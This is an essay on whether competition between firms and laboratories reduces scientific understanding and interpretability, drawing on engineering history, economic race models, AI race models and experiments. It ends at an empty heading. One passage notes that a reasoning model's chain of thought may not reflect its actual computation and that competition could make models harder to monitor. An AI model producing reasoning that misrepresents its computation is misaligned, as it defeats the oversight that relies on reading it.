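# Does competitive racing reduce scientific understanding and interpretability in engineering?

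## What racing, understanding and interpretability mean

Firms, laboratories and states often race to be first to publish the structure of a protein, land on the Moon or release the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) model. Some people suspect that competitors in such races stop studying a technology once it works, and so end up with things they cannot explain. This concern has become more pressing with the rise of frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, because they sell systems whose inner workings they can only partly explain.

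The suspicion that racing reduces understanding is hard to test, because engineers have usually built things that worked before anyone could explain them, whether or not they had a rival. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, called this the typical situation in a 1997 interview, Invention & Technology's *What Engineers Know*. He gave the example of thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, which began because people wanted to explain and calculate the performance of existing steam engines. So engineers' inability to explain a machine they built is not by itself evidence that they hurried.

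### Races and the priority rule

A race is a competition in which finishing before rivals brings a larger reward than finishing later with equally good work. Two laboratories working on the same protein are racing, because credit for a discovery goes mainly to whoever publishes it first, a convention called the priority rule. Scientists say a team has been scooped when a rival working on the same question publishes first. Two bakeries on one street compete without racing, since the second to open can still win customers with equally good bread. Being first usually matters less in commercial races than in scientific ones, because a late product can still sell, but the advantage varies a good deal from market to market.

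Racing may reduce understanding because working out why something works takes time. Every team chooses a maturation time (how long it works on a project before releasing it), and each extra month raises the chance that another team finishes first. If the reward depends on whether the project works, and knowing why earns nothing extra, studying the causes is an obvious thing to drop.

However, understanding can make a team faster. Vincenti's *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) compares the Wright brothers with their French competitors, who began experimenting with flying machines at roughly the same time. The Wrights worked out principles and tested shapes in a wind tunnel, while the French, who were not much inclined to theory, could sort good designs from bad only by flying them. The Wrights succeeded first. A competing team may therefore have its own reasons to seek understanding,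 at least the kind that speeds up the next design.

### Understanding, interpretability and four meanings of rigour

Scientific understanding means knowing why a system behaves as it does, well enough to predict its behaviour in untested conditions. The definition specifies untested conditions because people can predict that a bridge will carry the load it carried yesterday without knowing why it holds.

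Interpretability is narrower, and means how far people can work out the internal process by which a system, now usually an AI model, produces its output. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, the physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) distinguish it from explainability, the ability to connect a model's workings to what a field already knows. A researcher can interpret part of a model without explaining it, for example by finding out which visual patterns one layer of an image-recognition network responds to but not what those patterns correspond to in physics. They say explanation without interpretation is rare, because people have to identify some part or behaviour of a model before they can explain it.

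Complaints about haste often say that racing erodes "rigour", and the word runs together four things:

- reliable results, which hold up when somebody repeats the test
- a causal explanation of why they hold
- an artefact whose workings a person can read, part by part
- disclosure, which lets outsiders see the evidence or the thing itself

A chess program can be reliable without being understood. The best programs beat every human player, yet even the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain why a program chooses one move over another, as Jeannot (2026) points out in *The Industrialization of Research*. People trust the move because the program wins. Making the code public does not solve this problem. Anyone can download the code of Stockfish, one of the programs Jeannot names, and still not understand why it chose a particular move.

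Conversely, a good theory can give an unreliable prediction. Vincenti's *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (2001) describes how he tested a new theory of wings in a supersonic wind tunnel he ran in the late 1940s. The theory treated air as free of friction and predicted that a triangular wing would have less drag if its ridge, the thickest part, sat further forward. He and his colleagues built two triangular wings, and the one with the forward ridge had more drag. They suspected friction, which depends on whether the thin layer of air next to the surface flows smoothly or breaks into eddies. The drag measurements alone could not confirm this, so they spent about a month adapting a British technique. They coated the wings with a liquid and ran the tunnel to see which areas stayed wet, since smooth flow dries a surface more slowly. About three quarters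 of the wing with less drag had smooth flow, against one quarter of the other. The forward ridge had reduced drag from pressure, as the theory predicted, but had raised drag from friction by more.

Outsiders can easily confuse disclosure with understanding, because a company that understands its product but keeps the explanation secret looks much like one that has no explanation. Gambhir and colleagues class commercial language models as neither interpretable nor explainable because users have no access to them. That is fair from a physicist's point of view, but it doesn't establish what the developer knows. Developers publish system cards, which are reports on a model's tests, capabilities and risks, but they can describe a model's behaviour candidly and thoroughly in these cards without explaining any of it. The same caution applies to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed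 by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, because the evidence may consist of tests, explanations or both.

A system can be unreadable without being a failure. Physicists often train a model to imitate a slow simulation using a fraction of the computation. Gambhir and colleagues accept a black box for that job, provided that it reproduces the simulation accurately and people know where it stops being valid. A team that skips interpretability on such a task may have correctly judged that the task doesn't need it.

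### How engineers manage without theory

When theory is missing, engineers can use a method they call parameter variation to choose a design without knowing why one version performs better than another. They build versions of a device, systematically vary the quantities that define it and its operating conditions, and measure the performance each time. They tabulate the results so that a designer can look up the combination that suits the job. The method is far older than its name, and Vincenti later defined and analysed it as a historian.

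His main case was a set of propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley carried out at Stanford University from 1916 to 1926, when no comprehensive theory of propellers existed. They tested 125 propellers (Painter 2023, *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*), varying blade twist and other features of shape, the speed of the airstream and the speed of rotation. Aircraft designers used the resulting large catalogue of data for many years to match propellers to engines and airframes.

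*Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling*, by the historian James Hansen, follows another aeronautical project from start to finish and shows what such a catalogue leaves out. In May 1926, at a manufacturers' conference held by the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, somebody asked whether a metal shroud, or cowling, could cover more of an air-cooled engine without spoiling the cooling. Fred Weick, the engineer in charge, laid out ten shapes ranging from a bare engine to complete enclosure, and his team began testing them in a large wind tunnel in 1927. Everyone had assumed that full enclosure would overheat the engine, and at first it did. After the team altered the air inlet and exit and added internal baffles, the enclosed engine cooled about as well as a bare one, and the full cowling reduced drag 2.6 times as much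 as the best conventional design. It raised a test aircraft's speed from 118 to 137 miles per hour.

In early 1929, NACA put the cowling on a three-engined Fokker. The nose engine gave roughly the expected gain, but the two wing engines gave none, although the tunnel results had pointed to a larger improvement there. The engineers had not tested this condition, and their knowledge did not cover it. They responded with more parameter variation, trying the engine in twenty-one positions around the wing, and American designers adopted the best one. The laboratory began to study causes only in 1934, after the purely empirical approach had stalled, and had largely found them by the start of the Second World War.

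So for most of a decade, engineers successfully used a device they could not fully explain. A race probably wasn't the cause. Weick chose to measure first and explain later because the problem was too complicated for the theory of the day, and he did so before he had any known rival. Britain's National Physical Laboratory was developing a competing design, the Townend ring, but Hansen notes that neither laboratory seems at first to have known of the other's work. There was some competitive pressure, however, as aircraft makers were impatient for data, and a transatlantic quarrel with a long series of patent suits came later.

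Testing can produce understanding as well as tables of data. In the 1840s, when British engineers designed the Britannia Bridge, a railway bridge made of enormous hollow iron beams, they had no theory of how such beams fail. Their tests revealed that the top of the beam buckled under compression, a problem nobody had studied. What they learned about thin-walled structures later helped the designers of cranes, ships' hulls and eventually aircraft, Vincenti told Invention & Technology. Turning test results into understanding takes sustained work, and the worry about racing is that nobody will do it.

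### Why trained AI models are a special case

A propeller designer who lacks a theory of airflow still chooses the shape of the blade, but AI developers do not directly choose the equivalent in a network, which is a vast number of internal values called parameters. They choose the network's structure, the training data and the measure of success, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters until the network scores well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) states that developers need to design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

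Gambhir and colleagues take it as an axiom that machine-learned models differ from classical scientific ones only in size, since both turn inputs into predictions using parameters fitted to data. That seems right by definition, but size changes what people can do, because no one can read billions of parameters the way a physicist can read Newton's law of gravitation.

Even small networks resist casual reading. Sharkey and colleagues cite one that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and subtract twelve. The network had found a method based on Fourier transforms, which in effect turns each number into an angle and combines the angles with trigonometric identities such as

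cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

Researchers worked this out only afterwards, by studying the finished network.

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by identifying the computations inside it. Researchers split the network into components, form a hypothesis about what each one does, and test the hypothesis. One common test is ablation, which removes a component to see how much it contributed. Sharkey and colleagues consider a network understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it better.

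It takes less work to read a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Anyone can read this text, but the model produces it the same way it produces any other text, so it may not match the computation behind the answer. Monitorability is how reliably a reader can tell from the chain of thought what the model is doing. It can change with how developers build and train the model, and Horvitz and West have warned that competition could make models harder to interpret.

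An unhurried developer with no rivals would also end up with a model it could not explain, so much of the problem comes from the technology rather than from racing. But understanding a model takes extra work after the model is running, and developers facing a deadline tend to cut back on that kind of work.

### The understanding gap and the racing effect

The understanding gap is the difference between what a technology can do and what its makers can explain about it. Only the makers' knowledge counts, and it can shrink as well as grow. For example, Mendel's laws of heredity were forgotten until others rediscovered them (Pitt, 2001, *What Engineers Know*). The racing effect is the part of the gap that would not exist if the same work were done without rivals.

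To illustrate the difference, suppose that an AI system can do 100 kinds of task and its makers can explain how it does 50 of them. Each year they learn to explain 20 more, with or without rivals. They also add new kinds of task each year, 100 if they have rivals and 50 if they don't.

| | Tasks the system can do | Tasks its makers can explain | Understanding gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 50 | 50 |
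| With rivals, year 3 | 400 | 110 | 290 |
| Without rivals, year 3 | 250 | 110 | 140 |
| Without rivals, year 6 | 400 | 170 | 230 |

Understanding grows every year in both cases, and the gap widens in both. The lone team needs six years to build the system that the racers built in three, and by then its gap is 230. The racing effect is therefore 290 − 230 = 60, about a fifth of the racers' gap. The other 230 comes from the subject being difficult. Comparing the two teams in year 3 would give a difference of 150, but the lone team has a less capable system at that date and so has less to explain. (Someone who cares mainly about which systems are in public use in a given year might reasonably prefer the larger figure.)

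The racers in this example studied their system at the same yearly rate as the lone team but reached 400 tasks sooner, so a racing effect can exist even when nobody neglects research. The effect can also be negative. If the race attracted enough money for the racers to explain 50 tasks a year instead of 20, they would understand 200 tasks by year 3, and their gap of 200 would be smaller than the lone team's 230.

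Evidence of a racing effect therefore requires a comparison with similar work done under less competition. A large or growing gap is not enough. Similar work is hard to find because rivals concentrate on important problems, which may be harder and may attract better-funded teams. Either difference could be mistaken for an effect of racing or hide one. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein have found data that allow a fairly close comparison among biologists who determine protein structures. Such a comparison is much harder to find for frontier AI, since no laboratory trains a model of that size without rivals.

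## What formal models of races predict

A modeller can remove the rival from a race and leave everything else unchanged, a comparison that is hard to find in practice. But the result depends on what the modeller assumes about time, quality and the value of second place. Economists have modelled patent races since about 1980, and recent models of AI competition, such as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), build on that work.

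### Two scientists and one project

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models two equally able scientists working in secret on the same project. The project has a potential *P*, the credit a perfect answer would earn. Its quality *Q*(*m*) rises with the maturation time *m*, quickly at first and then more slowly, towards a maximum of 1. The finished work is worth *P* × *Q*(*m*). The first scientist to finish receives a share *a* of that value, and the second receives a smaller share *b*. Many earlier models gave the loser nothing, but Hill and Stein give the second scientist some credit because that is what happens in science.

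Each scientist first decides how much to invest in getting started, for instance by writing a grant proposal or trying to grow a protein crystal. The more she invests, the more likely she is to get started. If she does, she chooses *m* without knowing whether or when her rival started.

Suppose she has no rival. Each extra month of work improves the result but delays the reward, so she should stop when the proportional rate of improvement has fallen to her discount rate *r*, the rate at which a reward loses value by arriving later:

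*Q*′(*m*) / *Q*(*m*) = *r*

Here *Q*′ is the speed at which quality is improving. A rival makes waiting more expensive by adding the risk of being scooped. In the appendix to their article, Hill and Stein show that when both scientists respond sensibly to each other, the condition becomes

*Q*′(*m*) / *Q*(*m*) = *r* + *g*(*a* − *b*) / [Δ(2*a* − *g*(*a* − *b*))]

where *g* is the probability that the rival has entered the race and Δ measures how far apart the two starting dates are likely to be. The added term grows when a rival is more likely, when the winner's share exceeds the loser's by more, or when the two start closer together. Since *Q*′/*Q* falls as the work matures, a larger number on the right means stopping sooner. The first prediction follows: rivals shorten the maturation time and so lower the quality.

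The potential *P* appears in neither equation. It multiplies the value of every possible finishing date equally, so it cancels out, and a scientist with no rival would spend exactly as long on a famous problem as on an obscure one. Importance causes haste only by attracting rivals, which is the second prediction. More promising projects draw more competition, even though crowding makes a project less attractive. If an important project attracted less investment than a minor one, it would be both less crowded and more valuable, so scientists would want to invest more in it, contradicting the assumption.

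Together these give the third prediction, that the most important work is the most rushed. A planner who cares about the result and not about who gets the credit would rush less, choosing the same *m* as the scientist with no rival.

The first prediction is nearly an assumption. Quality in this model depends only on time, so anything that makes scientists hurry must lower it, and the model leaves out the possibility that a rival inspires someone to work harder on a given day. The other two predictions are more informative because they specify where the damage should occur, and evidence could show them to be false. *Q* stands for how well a scientist carries out the work, which in the terms used earlier is closer to reliability than to causal explanation. The model applies to understanding only to the extent that understanding takes time and earns credit.

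### How much difference a rival makes

The equations give the direction of the effect, but its size depends on the parameter values. For example, let *Q* = 1 − e^(−*m*), with *m* in years, and let the discount rate be 0.1 a year. Suppose a rival may finish at any moment, with a constant hazard of 1 a year, so the chance of still being first is 37% after one year and 14% after two. In Hill and Stein's model, the hazard comes from the rival's own choice of *m*, so this example is not an equilibrium of that model.

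| Situation | Best maturation time (years) | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| Rival, second place keeps half the reward | 1.52 | 0.78 |
| Rival, second place gets nothing | 0.65 | 0.48 |

With no rival, the condition above becomes 1/(e^*m* − 1) = 0.1, so *m* is the natural logarithm of 11, or 2.40. If second place gets nothing, the hazard adds to the discount rate, raising 0.1 to 1.1, and *m* falls to 0.65. The scientist cuts her time by about three quarters but loses only about half the quality, because the early months contribute most. Rushing is still her better choice, because if she took the full 2.40 years, she would be first only 9% of the time and her expected reward would be less than a third of what she gets by rushing.

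Letting second place keep half the reward recovers most of the lost quality. Real scientific races seem milder still, at least when measured by citations. Hill and Stein found that second-place papers receive 21% fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science*. If second place keeps 80% of the reward in the illustration, the best *m* is 2.18 years and the quality is 0.89, hardly different from working alone. So a model of this kind predicts serious damage only if scientists lose much more than citations by coming second, or believe they do.

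In Hill and Stein's model, if one scientist plans to finish a month sooner, the other's best response is to finish sooner too, but by less than a month. The two therefore settle at a positive *m* instead of cutting it to zero.

Racing can also change which projects people choose. Suppose one project is worth 100 and takes three years, and another is worth 50 and takes one. With the same discount rate and no rivals, the long project is worth 74 today and the short one 45. If each project has rivals with a hazard of 1, and second place gets nothing, the long project is worth about 4 and the short one about 17. Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus analysed this kind of distortion in *The Direction of Innovation* (2017), where racing draws firms towards inventions they can finish quickly. Firms could likewise choose a quick extension of an existing technology over a slow attempt to explain it, even if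 nobody does careless work on either.

Most of this theory concerns credit for publications, but the argument applies to engineering wherever the law or the market rewards being first. In Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, a reviewer of Hill and Stein's work notes a similar worry that rewarding the first to file a patent leads inventors to refine their inventions less.

### Haste without anyone deciding to hurry

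In Hill and Stein's model, scientists weigh benefits against drawbacks. Standards can also fall when nobody weighs them, if careless work is better rewarded and people copy success. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) simulates this process with an agent-based model, a computer program in which many individuals each follow simple rules.

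Each simulated scientist has a research strategy, which is mainly the sample size of her studies. A larger sample gives a study more statistical power, or a better chance of detecting a real effect, but it takes longer to collect, so another scientist may publish on the same question first. Each new generation of scientists mostly imitates the successful members of the last. When the simulation rewarded publishing first, the population evolved towards smaller samples, which made the research less reliable and the average study less informative. More intense competition made this worse.

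Tiokhin and colleagues then changed the rules of their model to see what would help. Rewarding second place more reduced the damage, as it does in Hill and Stein's model, and some journals already have policies that do this. Longer setup times for each study also helped. Suppose that a small study takes 10 days of data collection and a large one takes 40. If setting up either takes one day, a scientist can run nearly four small studies in the time of one large one. If setup takes 30 days, she can run fewer than two, and small studies lose much of their advantage. A requirement to register a plan in advance might therefore improve research just by adding to the setup time. Tiokhin and colleagues warn that reforms meant to make science more efficient, such as faster decisions by journals, could make research worse.

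They also found that large rewards for negative results led to smaller samples. A publication earned the same reward whatever the statistical power of the study behind it. Small studies often miss real effects, so when negative results were well rewarded, a scientist could do well by running many weak studies and publishing whatever came out. Paying directly for understanding may likewise produce many poor explanations if the buyer cannot tell them from good ones.

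*What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, an essay about the project, reports a referee's complaint that none of the findings were surprising given how the model was built. The complaint is fair about the main finding, because if large samples are slow to collect and working slowly loses races, selection will favour small samples. It is less fair about the findings on start-up costs and negative results, which few people would have guessed.

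Selection of this kind can also happen without a race. *The natural selection of bad science* presents another evolutionary model, in which laboratories compete on the number of papers they publish, and more successful laboratories pass on their methods to more successors. Effort reduces false positives but lowers output, so a careful laboratory is at a disadvantage even if nobody else is working on its question. Some of the harm people blame on racing may come from rewarding quantity, and protecting scientists who finish second would not fix that.

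### Models of AI races

The best-known model of an AI race is much simpler than these. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assumed that several teams are trying to build the first AI, that it will be enormously powerful, and that a team can move faster by skimping on safety precautions. They looked for the equilibrium, in which each team takes the precautions that suit it best given what the others do. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them raised the danger of a disaster, especially where taking risks mattered more than skill. They were surprised to find that the danger also rises as teams learn more about each other.

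The Anh Han and colleagues, in *To Regulate or Not* (2020), used an evolutionary model somewhat like Tiokhin's, in which AI developers copy successful strategies. Their results depended heavily on the length of the race. If a developer could achieve supremacy soon, those who ignored safety precautions won.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model how the number of competitors and their resources affect a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, spreading the same total budget over more firms leads the industry to spend more of it on speed and makes AGI more dangerous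 when it arrives.

Their model also has a critical market size, above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Below that size, each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that firms race anyway because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well take part and hope to win. The effect of extra money on risk also reverses at the critical size. More money always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few competitors it can also make AGI safer, because each firm has enough to spend on both speed and safety.

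*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) comes closest to modeling the understanding gap. Two firms choose how fast to advance their technology, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which could represent progress in research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed rate that is slower than full speed and that neither firm controls. Once the more advanced firm's technology passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Like the racers in the earlier example, the firms do no safety research that they could neglect, but racing still widens the gap between the technology and the threshold.

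When the two firms are level, they pause if they are only a little above the threshold and race if they are far above it, presumably because closing a large gap to the threshold would take too long to be worth the wait. If risk rises in direct proportion to this gap, a race remains possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms do at full speed.

These models differ on what would slow competitors down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, according to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, perpetual racing is possible when the risk is low but not when it is high. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that higher catastrophic risk does not deter the race and widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy a system at an expected loss. One likely reason is that the winner in its model takes nearly everything,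 so a firm that holds back has little to protect. The models also differ on secrecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about rivals raises the danger, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden capabilities make it harder for the two firms to keep to a slower pace.

These models describe safety effort rather than understanding, and a firm can make a product safer without explaining how it works, by testing it widely or restricting who may use it. Studying a system involves the same trade-off as safety work, because it uses staff, computing power and time that could have gone into being first. If this trade-off were the only factor, the models' results would also apply to understanding, and more rivals would mean less study.

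However, firms may cut understanding more readily than these models suggest. A catastrophe would hurt the firm that caused it, so even a selfish competitor has some reason to spend on safety, whereas an unexplained mechanism hurts nobody until it fails, and it may never fail. On the other hand, understanding can help a team win, while the models treat safety purely as a disadvantage in the race. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion, raised a version of this objection to Armstrong's model, suggesting that if a system has to be safe to be effective, teams will have reason to be safe in at least some respects.

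### Reasons to expect the opposite

Economists usually like competition, and some of their reasons apply to research. People who could lose a prize work harder for it. The priority rule also gives scientists a reason to publish a discovery instead of keeping it secret, so others can check it and build on it. Hill and Stein acknowledge both benefits, although their model leaves out how hard scientists work each day.

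Rivals also make it more likely that somebody solves the problem. If two scientists each have an independent 50% chance of getting a project started, the chance that at least one of them does is 75%. A hurried explanation may be better than none, particularly if others can improve it later.

Competition may even discourage cheating. *Competition for publication-based rewards* (Felgenhauer, 2024) models a researcher who needs a publishable result to get a job. He can keep running experiments in private and report only the one that works, or he can fake the result. The model then adds a competitor who works on a different question but wants the same job.

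An example with invented numbers shows how competition can reduce faking. Suppose a job is worth 100 points to a researcher. Faking uses up 40 points and always produces a publication, while honest experiments use up 10 and succeed 60% of the time. Without a competitor, faking is worth 100 − 40 = 60 and honesty 60 − 10 = 50, so he fakes. If a competitor halves his chance of getting the job after publishing, faking is worth 50 − 40 = 10 and honesty 30 − 10 = 20, so he is honest. He switches because the advantage of faking is guaranteed publication, which competition has made less valuable. Felgenhauer shows that in his model competition never pushes an honest researcher into faking, and that it also reduces the number of experiments researchers run in search of a lucky result. The average quality of publication decisions therefore stays the same or improves.

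This is a good argument about competition for jobs, but it has little bearing on racing. The two researchers work on different questions, so neither can scoop the other, and Felgenhauer leaves the case where publishing first matters to future work. The result also depends on competition making the reward less likely without making it more desirable. He points out that in a slump, when other jobs are scarce, applicants may value a post more and be more tempted by misconduct.

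### When a racer buys understanding

The Wright brothers' research helped them before anybody else had flown successfully. The direction of the racing effect therefore depends on whether a team's understanding benefits that team before the race ends. The earlier illustration, with the same discount rate of 0.1, hazard of 1 and no reward for second place, shows how sharply this changes a team's choices.

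Suppose a team has a working product and could spend six months finding out why it works before releasing it. Without rivals, the team should do this if the explanation would make the product at least 5% more valuable. In a race, the explanation would have to make the product at least 73% more valuable, because a rival could win during those six months.

Suppose instead that the team is still developing the product, and that two months of study would save four months of trial and error, so the team would finish two months sooner. That raises the expected reward by 20% for the racer and by less than 2% for the team without rivals. If the study costs a tenth of the expected reward in staff and equipment, only the racer should pay for it, so racing increases understanding and the racing effect is negative.

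Some knowledge would never reward the developer who acquires it, either during the race or afterward. A developer who cares only about profit ignores such knowledge with or without rivals, so its absence adds to the understanding gap but not to the racing effect. Racing discourages developers from seeking knowledge whose rewards would come too late.

The benefit also has to be private, because a team that publishes an explanation gains no lead from its work if the explanation speeds up its rivals just as much. The team could keep the explanation secret, but then the race would increase what the makers know while reducing what everyone else can check. When one race follows another, as with successive versions of a product, an explanation that arrives too late for one version may still help with the next if the two are similar enough and the firm survives to build it.

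This suggests that races change the kind of understanding people seek as well as the amount. A team in a race has good reason to study whatever is holding up its next design. It has less reason to study how the product will behave in rare conditions, because that knowledge is mostly useful after release, when users put the product in situations nobody tested. The team could therefore learn a great deal and still fall short of scientific understanding.

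## What controlled experiments show

Experiments can test whether hurrying makes people's work worse, as most formal models assume, and whether having a rival makes them work harder. The researcher decides who has a rival and gives everyone the same task.

### A guessing game with scooping

The most direct test is a computer game described in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019). The study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the hypotheses and planned analysis before the researchers collected the data, so they could not choose a hypothesis afterwards to fit the results.

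Each of 260 students at Arizona State University saw a grid of 25 black tiles, with yellow or blue underneath, and had to guess which colour was more common. They could click tiles to reveal their colours, but only one tile a second, and could guess whenever they liked. A correct guess earned a point, worth 15 cents, and a wrong one lost a point. A student who has revealed seven tiles and found six yellow ones has about an 88% chance of being right by guessing yellow, if every arrangement of colours is equally likely.

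Students without a rival played for 20 minutes and moved to a new grid after each guess, so even they had some reason to work quickly. Each student with a rival played the same grids as one earlier student, who had played alone. If the earlier student had guessed correctly in less time, the later one was scooped and neither gained nor lost anything on that grid. If the earlier student had guessed wrongly, the later one scored as usual.

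Half of the students also had to solve an arithmetic problem before turning over each tile. This gave competitors a second way to win, since a student who calculated faster could gather the same evidence in less time.

Competition reduced the number of tiles students turned over by about 3.7 per grid and their chance of a correct guess by about 7 percentage points. Among students who had to do arithmetic, the reductions were about 3.1 tiles and again about 7 points. These students could have protected their accuracy by calculating faster, but there was no evidence that they did; the estimated difference in solving time was 0.02 seconds per problem.

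That last result is inconclusive. The data are compatible with competitors solving each problem up to 0.4 seconds faster, and the arithmetic added only about 3.6 seconds to each tile, so competition might have increased their speed by up to roughly a tenth. Earlier experiments with similar tasks found that competition makes people work harder. Tiokhin and Derex suggest that their students could compete with less effort by guessing sooner than by calculating faster. If so, competition may increase effort mainly when people cannot win by cutting corners. They offer this explanation cautiously and note that the arithmetic may have been too easy to show a difference.

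The design could exaggerate the effect because competitors played a fixed set of grids instead of for a fixed 20 minutes, so some may have guessed quickly to finish the game sooner. It could also understate the effect, since the rivals were recordings of people who had not been competing and nobody faced an opponent who was also getting hastier. In the agent-based model that Tiokhin later built with Yan and Morgan, by contrast, everybody's sample size could shrink together.

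### Searching while somebody else might choose

Psychologists have studied a similar problem with a sampling game. A player gets two options, each like a slot machine with unknown payouts. She can draw from either as often as she likes to see what it pays, then makes one choice that counts. In the competitive version, two people explore the same pair of options, and whoever stops first picks one, leaving the other option for the second player.

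In the first experiment with this game, by Phillips and colleagues in 2014, people typically drew 18 times alone and once with a rival. *Decisions from experience* (Frey, 2020), again a registered report, repeated the comparison with 277 people recruited online, who drew about 14 times alone and about 4 times with a rival.

Frey also varied how misleading a small sample would be. In the simplest setting, neither option had rare extreme payouts, so a couple of draws usually revealed which was better. In the other two, the options usually paid nearly the same, but one occasionally paid far more or far less. A player who had not seen one of these outliers would tend to prefer the wrong option. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the option with the higher average payout. For the competitive version, it counts only the player who chose first.

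| Setting | Alone | With a rival |
|---|---|---|
| No rare extreme payouts | 90% | 83% |
| Moderately misleading | 89% | 74% |
| Extremely misleading | 74% | 62% |

Competition did more damage in the settings with rare events. Players drew about the same number of times in every setting, so they do not seem to have decided that rare events were unimportant. Small samples miss rare events, so searching less mainly reduces what racers learn about unusual conditions, even if they never chose to neglect them.

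In Frey's competitive game, each player had to wait for the other before every draw, which made searching slower and more tedious, so rivalry may not explain all of the reduction in search. In the first of three studies in *To act fast or to bide time?*, Markant, Phillips and colleagues had everyone play in pairs and wait for a partner, but in one group the partner's choice did not restrict the player's own. People in this group drew 5.1 times on average, against 2.1 in the competitive group, so rivalry itself reduced search by more than half.

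Markant and colleagues also told people what they would miss by stopping early. Every option had a common payout between −20 and 20 points, which came up 80% of the time, and a rare one between −200 and 200. Seeing even one rare payout made it much easier to pick the better option. Players knew this and practised with the options beforehand. Yet competitors saw no rare payout in 65% of cases, compared with 40% for people whose partner could not take an option from them.

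### How people learn to hurry

The two groups seem to have started with similar plans. In the first game, the player who stopped first in each pair had drawn about as often in the competitive group as in the other. Over eight games, the competitors drew less and less, while the others drew slightly more. People seem to have learned to hurry from losing, since players whose rival chose first in the opening game had more than three times the odds of a shorter search in the second.

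The second study found the same pattern, but the third did not. In the third, Markant and colleagues told players how many of the four options were worth having, and the amount of searching neither declined over time nor depended on who had lost the previous game. Losing may therefore cause haste, but not consistently.

People searched longer when the loser would still have a choice. With two players and four options, the loser could pick from the remaining three, and people drew about 2.6 times, compared with 1.7 when there were only two options. They also searched a little longer when only one of the four options was a gain than when three were, perhaps because they expected a rival to need more time to find the good one. A simpler explanation is that people who keep seeing losses keep looking. Markant and colleagues fitted several decision rules to the choices and concluded that players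 weighed the value of another draw against the risk of losing first pick.

This appears to conflict with Frey's finding that people searched equally little in every setting, but the studies varied different things. Markant's players could see how many options there were, and in the third study they knew how many were gains. Frey's players could learn that a setting contained rare outliers only by drawing until they got one. Competitors can probably adjust more easily to a risk they know about than to one they have to search for.

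In the second study, some players learned after each game what their option had been worth, and some also learned what their rival's had been worth. Markant and colleagues expected this feedback to teach players the value of searching longer, but it made no detectable difference.

### Why less search can be the better choice

The scoring of the tile game shows why the competitors were not necessarily being foolish. Let *p* be a student's chance of guessing correctly and *q* the rival's. A right answer gains a point and a wrong one loses a point, so a student who guesses first can expect 2*p* − 1 points. A student who guesses second scores only if the rival was wrong, so the expected score is (1 − *q*)(2*p* − 1).

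If the rival is right 90% of the time, a student who guesses just before the rival, with an 85% chance of being right, can expect 0.70 points. Turning over every tile would make her certain of the answer, but if she then finished second, she could expect only 0.10 points.

If the rival is careless and right only 55% of the time, guessing first on equally poor evidence is worth 0.10 points, while waiting until she is certain is worth 0.45, so a hasty rival gives her a reason to be careful. This holds only because the game marks every guess immediately and gives no credit for a wrong one. In science, a wrong paper may keep its credit for years. Tiokhin and Derex point out that researchers never repeat most published psychology studies, and continue to cite those that fail to replicate.

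Players often do not know how long a rival will search. It then makes sense to err on the early side, because stopping slightly too late can lose almost everything, while stopping slightly too early loses only a little accuracy. Phillips and colleagues found in simulations that this uncertainty favours very short searches when players are competing for few options.

Frey also calculated how many seconds each person spent per unit of expected reward. By this measure, most competitors stopped close to the best point, while people searching alone in the simplest setting made about 12 more draws than they needed to. The measure favours short searches, since spending the least time per unit of reward may not leave a person with the most reward once time is accounted for. Still, drawing 14 times when two draws would do wastes effort, and competition can prevent that.

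Competitors also valued choosing before the other player, rating its importance at 70 on average on a scale from 0 to 100. Most said, however, that they would choose the better option over going first if they couldn't have both. Some of their haste may therefore come from wanting to stay in control rather than from a calculation about money.

The two-option game leaves out the main reason to worry about hasty research, which is that when scientists or engineers race to an answer, other people use it and bear some of the harm if it is wrong. In the game, the two players always divide the same two options. Better information changes who gets the better one but not their combined total, so the pair loses nothing by searching less.

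### A simulated AI race

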